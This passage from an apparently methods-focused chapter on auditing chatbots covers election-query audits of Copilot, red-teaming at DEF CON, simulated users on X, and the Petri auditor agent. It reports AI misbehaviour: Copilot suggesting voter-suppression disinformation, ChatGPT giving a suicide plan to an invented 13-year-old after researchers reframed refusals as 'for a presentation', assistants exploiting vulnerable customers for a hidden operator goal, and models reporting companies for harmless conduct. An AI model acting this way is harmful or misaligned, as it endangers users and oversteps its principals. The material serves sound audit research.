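The organisers of the 2024 event changed the rules. Participants examined a single model, OLMo, and had two days to write "flaw reports" on behaviour that departed from the model's documentation. *To Err is AI* (2024) counts 495 participants, 200 reports and $7,400 in prize money paid out of a possible $10,000. In 2023 each participant had submitted nearly three conversations on average; in 2024 there were two reports for every five people. A panel judged the reports, and the aim was now to find major flaws and not just one-off tricks, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. (CSET is a research centre on technology and security at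 Georgetown University.)

### What everyday users notice

Journalists and hackers are not typical users. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argued that ordinary users find faults that organised audits miss, even when they know nothing about how the system works. Some faults appear only in daily use, and users may recognise a slight or a stereotype that a tester from another background would not notice.

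One of their examples is Twitter's tool for cropping photographs. In 2020 some users suspected that it favored white faces, so they posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which the preview would show. Twitter had tested the tool before release and found no racial bias. After the complaints it tested again, found a small bias toward white faces and toward women, and largely stopped automatic cropping.

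By the definitions used here, users who act on their own initiative are doing something closer to a non-invasive audit. Organisers of public red-teaming hope to draw on the same kind of knowledge. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) recommends involving the public to bring in the concerns of particular communities and to teach people how these systems fail.

Users who test chatbots also contribute their way of talking. According to OODA Loop, the DEF CON analysts noticed that people naturally tell a chatbot their preferences and personal circumstances, and that hackers use similar details to steer a model. A user can therefore unintentionally lead a chatbot to give a pleasing but false answer. The broadcasters could not detect this with their 30 short questions, which came from search engines.

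Everyday users are much less able to spot errors that look right. Twitter's users could see which face the preview showed, but people who ask a chatbot about surrogacy law usually ask because they don't know the law. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. When Gemini presented a satirical Radio France sketch about Elon Musk as news, it took a Radio France journalist to explain what the programme was.

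### Why use people at all?

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowd-sourced design largely because it reduced legal risk. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated queries and fake accounts, and in 2014 an American researcher who broke those terms risked prosecution under federal computer fraud law. A real person with a real account is an ordinary user, even if an auditor pays them, and can collect much the same data.

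For chatbots this reason is weaker, since developers sell API access so that programs can send queries. It still partly applies because, as Wang and colleagues found, the API does not reliably behave like the chat window, which is what the public uses. Hiring people also does not solve the legal problem for every kind of test, because a company's terms can forbid people as well as programs from getting round its safeguards. This problem did not arise at DEF CON because the companies cooperated with the organisers.

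Auditors now also need people to judge what a system produces, which mattered less for the platforms of 2014. A program can record the order of search results or the price of a flight, and a simple calculation will show whether two users got different ones. A chatbot answers in prose, and someone has to decide whether the answer is true and fair. A program could have sent the broadcasters' 2,760 queries in an afternoon, but the 271 journalists were there to judge the answers, in 14 languages and with knowledge of their own countries' news.

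That work is slow, and the EBU and BBC say that evaluations need to be faster, more frequent and larger. Language models can do some of the grading, as they did for the donated chat logs, if people check a sample by hand.

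## Scraping audits: automated questions about elections

Some facts about a chatbot's reply, such as whether it answered at all, don't require a journalist's judgment. A program can record refusals thousands of times in any language, so scraping audits are well suited to studying them.

In spring 2024, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for campaign strategies for the coming European Parliament election. When they asked how to keep Dutch voters at home, Copilot suggested spreading false information through anonymous channels, with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese". Microsoft and Google then made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) examined how consistently the chatbots refused. An earlier, longer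 report by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, *(S)elected Moderation*, gives much of the detail.

### Two thousand questions to Copilot

The researchers wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, 50 about the European election and 50 about the US presidential election. Twenty questions in each set matched questions in the other set except for the election named. The team translated all 100 into nine more languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. On 17 and 18 July 2024, AI Forensics' program submitted each of the 1,000 prompts to Copilot twice through the public web page and saved the replies.

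Every query came from an internet address in the Netherlands, with the same browser and system settings. If the German questions had come from Berlin and the English ones from London, nobody could have told an effect of language from an effect of place. The price is that the results describe a user in the Netherlands, and someone asking in Greek from Athens might have had different replies. (Stanusch and colleagues call this a sock-puppet approach. The program had a location and a browser but no invented identity, so by the definitions used here it is scraping.)

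A chatbot may refuse because the model was trained to, or because a separate filter added by the company replaces the model's reply with a stock message. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at the code of Copilot's web page. Ordinary answers appeared in a text block, while blocked ones appeared in an element labelled "meta-disclaimer", always with the same words: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results."

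Stanusch and colleagues call the filter "active moderation" and changes to the model through further training "passive moderation". They counted only blocks by the filter. For example, they did not count ChatGPT's reply that it had no information about the result of the US election, because this was an ordinary reply and the conversation could continue.

The label is good evidence that a separate mechanism stopped the answer, but it does not show whether that mechanism reacted to the question, a draft of the answer, or both.

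### What Copilot blocked

Copilot blocked 502 of the 1,000 queries about the European election and 542 of the 1,000 about the American one. The blocking rate varied widely by language.

| Language | European election | US election |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% |
| Polish | 80% | 68% |
| Italian | 74% | about 50% |
| French | 72% | 74% |
| Spanish | 58% | about 50% |
| German | 28% | 20% |
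| Romanian | 20–30% | 64% |
| Swedish | 20–30% | about 50% |
| Greek | 20–30% | 20% |

These figures come from Romano and colleagues; the later chapter gives 93% for English on the European election. Dutch, the tenth language, was also below 30% on that election. The number of speakers does not explain the pattern, since German has the most native speakers in the EU. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft lacked data in some languages, made a technical mistake or treated the languages differently on purpose.

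The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, with ten questions per election in five languages, or 100 conversations for each chatbot. The comparison between the three companies therefore rests on much less evidence than the comparison between Copilot's languages. Gemini refused 98 of its 100 requests. It answered only the two German requests for the latest election news, mostly with irrelevant links to YouTube Music. The researchers found no blocking layer in ChatGPT.

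To find out what set off the filter, the researchers also replaced "EU" in the ten European questions with "European", "European parliamentary", "Euro" or "European Union", and did the same with five terms for the United States. Copilot blocked 81% of the questions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". Because the rest of the question stayed the same, the keyword probably caused the difference, as the name on a résumé does in an older audit study. Overall, Copilot blocked 72% of the questions with European terms and 91% of those with American terms, but this gap is harder to interpret because only four of the ten questions had a counterpart in the other set.

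A filter that blocks wrong answers about elections also blocks right ones, including the date of the vote, so a high block rate does not mean that users get good information. Stanusch and colleagues favour strict blocking because chatbots make mistakes about elections. ChatGPT, for example, told them that no EU member state has compulsory voting, when five do.

The rates also changed quickly. Three months later the researchers repeated the 50 European questions by hand in four languages. Copilot's block rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, though Microsoft had not announced a change. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of three German state elections by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, recorded an increase that autumn. Across its 598,717 responses, Copilot blocked about 35% of questions in August 2024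 and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch had reported the problem to Microsoft. The two results may both be right, because the questions and languages were different. Within the German study, Copilot's block rate was about 80% for questions about how to vote but as low as 2% for some questions about parties and candidates.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

People now see AI answers without opening a chatbot, in the summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, scraped these summaries for 40 days in March and April 2026. Their program collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, typed each one into a fresh browser with no history, and saved the page. The program ran all 55,393 searches from Northern Virginia.

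Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the searches, but for only 7.5% of those about politics. The rate for health was 26.6%, although Google says it is cautious with sensitive topics. The form of the search mattered more than its subject. Searches that began with a question word such as "how" or "who" produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches.

The researchers then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that Google cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these unsupported claims were not mentioned in the cited pages, though they may still have been true. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. Over half of the searches were about sport, so the 11.0% figure is weak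 evidence about election answers in particular.

### How many times to ask

A chatbot can answer a question one day and refuse it the next, even when nothing has changed. Auditors therefore repeat their queries, and they need to know how much they can learn from a given number of repeats.

Suppose that a chatbot refuses 3 times in 10 runs. The obvious estimate is 30%, but many other refusal rates could easily have produced the same result. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses for its model tests:

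$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of refusals, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three refusals in 10 runs give an interval of 11% to 60%, while 300 refusals in 1,000 runs give 27% to 33%. The simpler formula in most textbooks, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns. If a chatbot never refuses in 30 runs, the simple formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 11%.

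An auditor who sees no failures can still calculate the highest plausible failure rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of no failure in 3,000 independent runs is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. So 3,000 answers without a failure are still compatible with a 0.1% failure rate, or about 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from the questions the auditor cares about, and repeats of one prompt are not. If a chatbot always blocks the same 30% of election questions and never blocks the rest, an auditor who repeats one of the blocked questions 1,000 times will be blocked every time. The formula then gives an interval of 99.6% to 100%, which is correct for that question but far above the 30% rate for election questions in general.

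Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search, three times each. It refused about 1% of them, and for 99.5% of the questions it either refused all three times or answered all three times. The repeat runs therefore added almost no information about refusals, but they did show that the sources often changed. For questions taken from Reddit's large communities, two runs of the same question drew on an identical set of posts only 42% of the time.

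Statisticians measure how alike the repeats are with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if repeats of a prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts and 1 if they are always the same. If an auditor asks $m$ prompts $R$ times each, the result is worth about as much as

$$\frac{mR}{1 + (R-1)\rho}$$

independent queries. With $\rho = 1$ this is just $m$, however large $R$ is. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a typical $\rho$ of 0.74 in tests of models that write code. With five runs per problem, the correct interval for new problems was about twice as wide as the one that treated every run as independent. For the same reason, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit with 37,000 runs, takes the prompt and not the run as its unit when it compares systems.

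Asking the same question repeatedly is still useful when that particular question matters, such as one about the date of an election, because the auditor can estimate how often the answer is wrong.

In the Copilot audit, each figure in the table comes from 50 questions asked twice, equivalent to between 50 and 100 independent queries. Assuming 50, the confidence interval for English on the European election is 79% to 96%, and for German 17% to 42%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The chapter singles out a smaller difference in Dutch, where Copilot blocked 45% of the American versions of 20 twin questions and 25% of the European versions. With only 20 questions, the intervals are 26% to 66% and 11% to 47%, so this difference could be due to chance.

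The keyword test shows how much the choice of questions can affect the results. With the word "EU", Copilot blocked 80% of the ten European questions across five languages. For the full 50 questions in the same languages, it blocked about half on average. The researchers drew the ten at random and do not explain the gap, but a sample that small can easily be unrepresentative.

### The web page and the API

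Web pages are awkward to scrape because their layouts change and companies try to detect and stop automated visitors. AlgorithmWatch managed to automate Copilot's page in 2024 but not Gemini's or ChatGPT's, so it questioned those models through their APIs. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), however, describes a program that operated the public pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 cited sources. An API is still cheaper and more reliable, and many auditors use one.

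Testing the election safeguards through the API instead of the web page would have reversed the result. Romano and colleagues took ten of the earlier campaign prompts, all of which Gemini had refused on its web page, and sent them to eleven Gemini and OpenAI models through their APIs. None of the 110 replies was a refusal, and five of the models explained how to dissuade Dutch voters from voting.

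AlgorithmWatch had the same experience. It found that 45% of the answers Gemini gave through the API about the first German state elections it examined were inaccurate, as were 60% before the next one. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google replied that people normally use Gemini through its app or web page, where the company could not reproduce the answers. AlgorithmWatch agreed that Gemini's page blocked election questions very effectively, but the API had no such filter, so the errors could still reach the public through other products built on it.

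*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that the problem persists. In June 2026, the researchers tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. When they asked ordinary voters' questions, 29% of the answers in English and 45% of those in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or wrong. They reached five of the models through an API, with web search switched on, and typed the questions to Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable API. They warn that the API may lack the election safeguards of the public products, and that they asked each question only once. Meta's model had the lowest accuracy in English, but some of the gap could come from the different method of access. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) has a similar weakness. For the 2024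 US election, it used a bot to collect Copilot's answers and the API to collect ChatGPT's.

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared APIs with voice apps. They gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok the same spoken account of a quarrel that had ended in an injury, 30 times through each company's API and 30 times through its voice app. (Claude's API does not accept sound, so it got a transcript and measurements of the voice.) No model asked whether the speaker was safe through the API, but in the apps the models asked in 4 to 22 of the 30 runs. Thirty runs are enough to show that the channels differed for this one story, but not why, because the API and the app used different versions of each model.

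### Auditing a copy

Some chatbots have no API. Shops, banks and schools build them on someone else's model and offer them only on their own websites. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) consider a workaround in which the auditor obtains the chatbot's system prompt, gives it to the same underlying model through that model's API, and questions this copy automatically.

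They advise against using a copy if the auditor has the resources to test the real chatbot. Otherwise, the auditor should know which model the chatbot uses, have API access to it, and know the system prompt. Without these, the copy probably won't behave like the original. Finally, the auditor should consider any protection outside the model. A copy that lacks it can still be useful, but not for judging the behaviour the protection is meant to change. Their example is Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that uses a calculator for arithmetic. A copy without the calculator would make arithmetic mistakes that pupils never see.

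Researchers compared Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with a copy they built themselves. They put 720 prompts to the real Rufus by hand, in several dialects of English, then built the copy from a system prompt posted online and a small OpenAI model, although Rufus runs on Amazon's own model. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. That is better than one might expect from such a rough copy, though raw agreement can be high by chance if most answers are confident.

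However, the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not use it to check whether answers were correct. The real Rufus went wrong 6% of the time on questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the questions left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, it went wrong 69% of the time, usually by searching for other products.

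An auditor who had copied Copilot in 2024 would have had a worse problem, because the copy would have lacked the blocking layer that the audit was meant to examine.

### Is it the right model?

An auditor who uses an API also may not know which model wrote the answers. Many companies sell access to models that others have published, and the customer receives only text, so a seller could answer some requests with a cheaper model and keep the difference. The auditor would then publish results about a model that had written only some of the answers.

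Statistical tests can detect a substituted model if the auditor has the weights of the advertised one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test. The auditor privately runs the advertised model to generate many answers to a prompt, scores them together with the seller's answer, and records where the seller's answer ranks. If the same model wrote them all, every rank is equally likely. If the seller's answers cluster at some ranks over many prompts, the seller is using a different model.

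Honest sellers make this harder because they also alter the text when they add system prompts, discourage repetition or change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these changes.

1. The auditor sends, say, 200 prompts and has the genuine model calculate how surprising each word of the seller's answers is. If $s_t$ is the surprise at word $t$, $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect there and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the score of an answer is

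$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

2. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most honest changes, because they shift all the answers together.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest set-ups of the genuine model would normally produce, the test flags the seller.

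The company tried the test on 26 services it assumed were honest, which offered two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The company then simulated fraud by mixing in answers from other models. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and one answer in ten from a substitute, the test caught at least 69% of the frauds in 13 of 16 set-ups. It did worst on the substitute most like the original, the previous release of Qwen. When the developer's own platform supplied the older model's answers under ordinary settings, the test caught none of the frauds, even with 400 requests. The rank-based test also caught none of the simulated frauds in the two set-ups where the company tried it, though the company had adapted this rival method itself.

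These checks don't work for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because their weights are secret, so an auditor has to trust the developer about which version answered. Even with open models, a seller who recognised the test could send those requests to the genuine model, so the prompts have to look like ordinary traffic. Prompts in a scraping audit of any product have to look ordinary too.

### Whether auditors may do this

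Terms of service that forbid automated queries often make no exception for research. TikTok's terms allowed scraping for non-commercial research in 2021 but forbade it by the end of 2022. A ban has no downside for a company and keeps competitors out, so some companies have one even though they do not mind researchers. Staff at one large platform told a research team that it could collect data, but the platform's legal department advised against confirming this to a journal.

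The risk of prosecution in the United States came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or beyond one's authorisation. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their authorisation. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on audit designs, and other researchers challenged the law in court. Some of them wanted to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington held that breaking a site's terms in this way is not a crime under the Act.

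One trial court's judgment does not bind the others, but the Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Searching for security holes clearly counts as such research, but it is less clear that auditing for bias or wrong election dates does.

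Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close an auditor's account. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram under legal pressure from Facebook. Defending a lawsuit can ruin a researcher even if they would have won, and the risk is worst for people on short contracts or visas. In 2022, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that fear of lawsuits was significantly hindering research in the public interest. It recommended targeted changes to the computer fraud law, contract law and copyright law. Copyright law matters because it restricts bypassing technical protections, even for someone who copies nothing of value.

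In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. Companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The promise not to suspend accounts matters for audits of safeguards, because questions that test a safeguard look just like attempts to misuse the chatbot. The same year, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI models from the ban on breaking technical protections.

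Congress has not passed a safe harbour for AI audits. In 2026 American auditors still depend on the court rulings, the prosecutors' policy and individual companies' promises. EU law gives researchers some rights to data from the largest platforms.

Researchers scrape anyway, and they publish their methods. Xu and colleagues removed the browser signal that shows a program is in control, and their program typed each search letter by letter with random pauses. When Google demanded proof that the visitor was human, the program put the search back in the queue without trying to get past the test. Such a test is a technical barrier rather than just a contract term, so after *Van Buren* an auditor who bypasses one is in a weaker legal position.

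## Agent audits: simulated users on a live platform

Xu and colleagues scraped Google using a fresh browser with no history, so their results describe what Google shows a visitor it has almost no data on. A platform that has data on someone's age, location and past clicks can show that person different content. To see that content, an auditor needs an account with a history. In an agent audit, automated accounts build that history by using the platform.

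Older agent audits followed fixed rules, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag. Auditors can now have a language model read each post and decide how a particular kind of person would react. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* to audit how X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts. The language model was their tool rather than the system under audit, but the same design could work for auditing a chatbot that remembers its users.

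### Fourteen invented voters

The researchers created 14 personas. They drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and home city from population statistics, and its politics from a scheme by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that sorts Americans into nine groups. One persona is a white woman under 30 in Massachusetts who finished high school and belongs to the "Outsider Left", liberal voters with little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party. Whenever one of her accounts was shown a post, a program sent the post and her description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

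The plan gave each persona 80 accounts. GPT-4o played this young woman from Massachusetts on all 80 of her accounts, but only 20 gave X her own details. Another 20 connected from California, 20 gave a birth date that made her 50 to 64, and 20 had a man's name.

The 1,120 accounts cited in the paper's abstract correspond to 80 for each of 14 personas. According to an appendix, many failed X's verification at sign-up, and only 826 ran. They browsed X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They were scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, split evenly between "For You", the feed ranked by X's algorithm, and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The average account was active for 13 days, and together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 post views.

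### Separating age from behaviour

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether X shows older people more politics. An auditor with scripted accounts might create a 25-year-old who likes posts about music and a 55-year-old who likes posts about politics, and compare their feeds. If the auditor ran all four combinations of age and taste, the shares of political posts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

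| | Likes music | Likes politics |
|---|---|---|
| Shows age 25 | 20% | 45% |
| Shows age 55 | 25% | 50% |

The scripted audit finds a gap of 30 percentage points, between 20% and 50%. Only 5 of those points come from age, and the other 25 come from what the accounts liked. Audits with human volunteers also mix the effects of age and behavior, because real 55-year-olds behave differently from 25-year-olds.

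In slightly simpler notation than their own, the quantity that Morosini and colleagues want is

$$D_r = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid b, r) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid a, r).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two values of a signal available to X, such as two birth dates. $Y$ is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value. The rule by which the account reacts to posts, $r$, is the same in both terms, so the difference can only come from the signal. In the invented example, $D_r$ is 5 points in either column. The scripted audit uses a different $r$ in each term.

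The account's actions can change even though the rule stays fixed. If X shows the "older" account more politics, GPT-4o has more political posts to like, and X may then show it even more. The estimate rightly includes this feedback, because a real user would experience it too.

### What X showed them

The researchers first compared the two feeds. A language model labelled posts as political, left-leaning, right-leaning or polarising (setting groups against each other in a moral conflict), and a standard classifier picked out the toxic ones. The percentages in the last three columns are relative changes from "Following" to "For You".

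| Type of post | Share of "Following" | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but the absolute increase was small, from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 14% to 70% for the relative increase. The share of political posts rose by more percentage points, from 38% to about 43%. Right-leaning posts increased for both groups of personas, which is hard to explain as X showing people what they already agree with. The fall in left-leaning posts across all personas could be due to chance.

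The split by politics rests on only eight left-leaning personas and six right-leaning ones. X also influenced the "Following" feed, because each account had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. All the accounts were new and were studied in the weeks after an election that the right had won.

The researchers then estimated how signals of age, gender and location each affected the gap between the two feeds for each type of post. Averaged over all personas, only two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level. Showing an older age widened the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and showing a more urban location narrowed the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Eighteen tests will produce about one such result by chance, and neither effect remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

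An average effect can be near zero because effects on different personas cancel out. If an older age adds 5 points of political posts for one persona and removes 5 for another, the average is zero even though age changed what X showed both. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona. Of these 252 effects, 26 passed the threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance. For all six outcomes (the five in the table and posts from widely followed authors), joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona.

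The researchers call this part exploratory. Failed sign-ups left only about 15 accounts per group, so the audit gives fair evidence that X responded to these signals for some users, but weak evidence about which users. It also can't show whether X detected every signal, because X asks for a birth date but would have to guess gender from the account's name.

### Invented teenagers on ChatGPT

The best-known tests of chatbots with invented users have been simpler. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, reports on conversations between ChatGPT and three invented 13-year-olds. "Bridget" is depressed, "Sophie" is fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers typed the users' messages themselves.

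The researchers registered a free account for each persona, gave its age as 13, and worked through 20 prepared prompts in up to two hours. If ChatGPT refused, they said the question was "for a presentation" or for a friend. If it suggested a next step that seemed likely to lead to harmful content, they accepted. They classed an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. Within two minutes, ChatGPT had given Brad a personal plan for getting drunk, and after 65 minutes it had given Bridget a suicide plan.

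The 53% figure that most coverage repeated comes from a different test. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and classed 638 of the 1,200 answers as harmful. These requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts, and few of the prompts mentioned an age, so the 53% is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats children. Only 36 prompts produced any harmful answers, and 89% of the answers to those 36 were harmful. Since most prompts produced harmful answers nearly always or never, the 1,200 answers give an auditor little more information than 60 would.

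The Center describes no adult accounts for comparison, so ChatGPT may have treated the 13-year-olds exactly as it treated adults, or somewhat more carefully. In either case, the conversations show that it gave dangerous answers to accounts registered to children, which is serious. According to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on better ways to detect signs of distress.

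In November and December 2025, the Center and CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence. The chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They discouraged the violence in 12% of cases on average, though Claude did so in 76%. Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the test.

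OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates it an "unacceptable risk" after a test with more than 4,000 prompts, some from before the launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

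OpenAI objected that the link to a parent's account takes some hours to become active, according to *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026, in Korean). If so, those conversations may only show that a new account has no protection in its first hours. That would still matter to parents, but it is a much narrower fault than alerts that never work. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by linking the accounts several days before starting.

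### Changing one sentence

A chatbot audit can include the comparison that *Fake Friend* lacked. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants whose operator has secretly told them to promote one option. In their example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Half of the simulated customers add a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," while the other half say that money is not an issue.

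The researchers first asked each model for its own recommendation and then told it to promote the other option. They counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, for example by arguing that someone short of money should take the voucher. To measure the extra exploitation associated with vulnerability, they calculated how much the hidden goal raised this count for vulnerable customers and subtracted the increase for the other customers.

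Across nine open models with a plainly stated goal, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot. One of the newest models in the test, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the operator's option.

These customers each sent one message and had no history, so the test could cover 15 models and 619,600 replies, but it would miss anything that develops over weeks.

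### Letting a model ask the questions

Bridget's conversation took up to two hours of a researcher's time. An auditor agent is a language model that does this work, planning and carrying out the questioning of another model, the target. Anthropic released a well-known one, Petri, as free software in October 2025. An audit with Petri goes through these steps:

1. A person writes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, the target works in a company's accounts department and finds signs that a manager is stealing, and the auditor should see whether it helps to hide this.
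2. The auditor agent fills in the details. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools such as an email system, along with the results these tools return.
3. The conversation runs for many turns. The auditor agent adapts to what the target does, and it can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery, help with harmful requests and other behaviour. People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

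Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A person with a fixed list of questions would probably not have thought to test for that.

Petri usually reaches its target through an API and writes the system prompt itself, so it examines a model rather than the product the public uses. Because the auditor agent searches for bad behaviour, the share of conversations in which it finds some does not measure the failure rate for ordinary users. The same was true of the success rates at DEF CON. Researchers have also planted faults themselves to study how reliably auditor agents find them.

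### Do simulated users behave like people?

The simulated users on X behaved unlike real people in at least one respect. In more than 243,000 decisions, GPT-4o chose to read the replies to 57% of the posts, liked 6%, and followed 13 authors. Few people open the replies to more than half of the posts they see. The instructions probably contributed, since they told GPT-4o to choose something other than ignoring the post at least once in every five posts. It also judged each post separately, with no memory of the previous ones, so it could not lose interest after seeing many posts.

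Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters little for the effects of age, gender and location. Their accounts only need to behave identically within a persona and realistically enough for X to personalise the feed. Any quirk of GPT-4o that adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison then cancels out.

Their own results weaken this argument. They found that the effect of a signal depends on the persona, that is, on how the account behaves. If so, an account that behaves unlike any real person may reveal an effect that no real person experiences. The comparison of the two feeds is even more vulnerable to this problem. An agent that opens the replies under posts it dislikes may lead X to show it more such posts, which could account for some of the toxic posts that left-leaning personas saw.

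Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tried to make the behaviour of 68 accounts more lifelike. Each account spent a day searching for videos on its assigned topic, such as vaccination or US politics, and watching those that matched its opinion. It then used TikTok's recommended feed for 9 to 15 days. GPT-4.1 checked each video's description and audio transcript against the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. Real viewers are less consistent, but these accounts kept responding to what TikTok offered, whereas many accounts in earlier audits had stopped after the first phase.

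On US politics, TikTok's recommendations drifted towards videos critical of the right, while earlier audits had found a drift in the opposite direction. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the difference. Differences in how the accounts behaved could also explain it.

Invented chatbot users have a similar problem. Bridget asks 20 questions about self-harm in one sitting. Some teenagers may do that, but donated chat histories show that many of the worst conversations develop gradually from ordinary ones.

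### When the system notices the test

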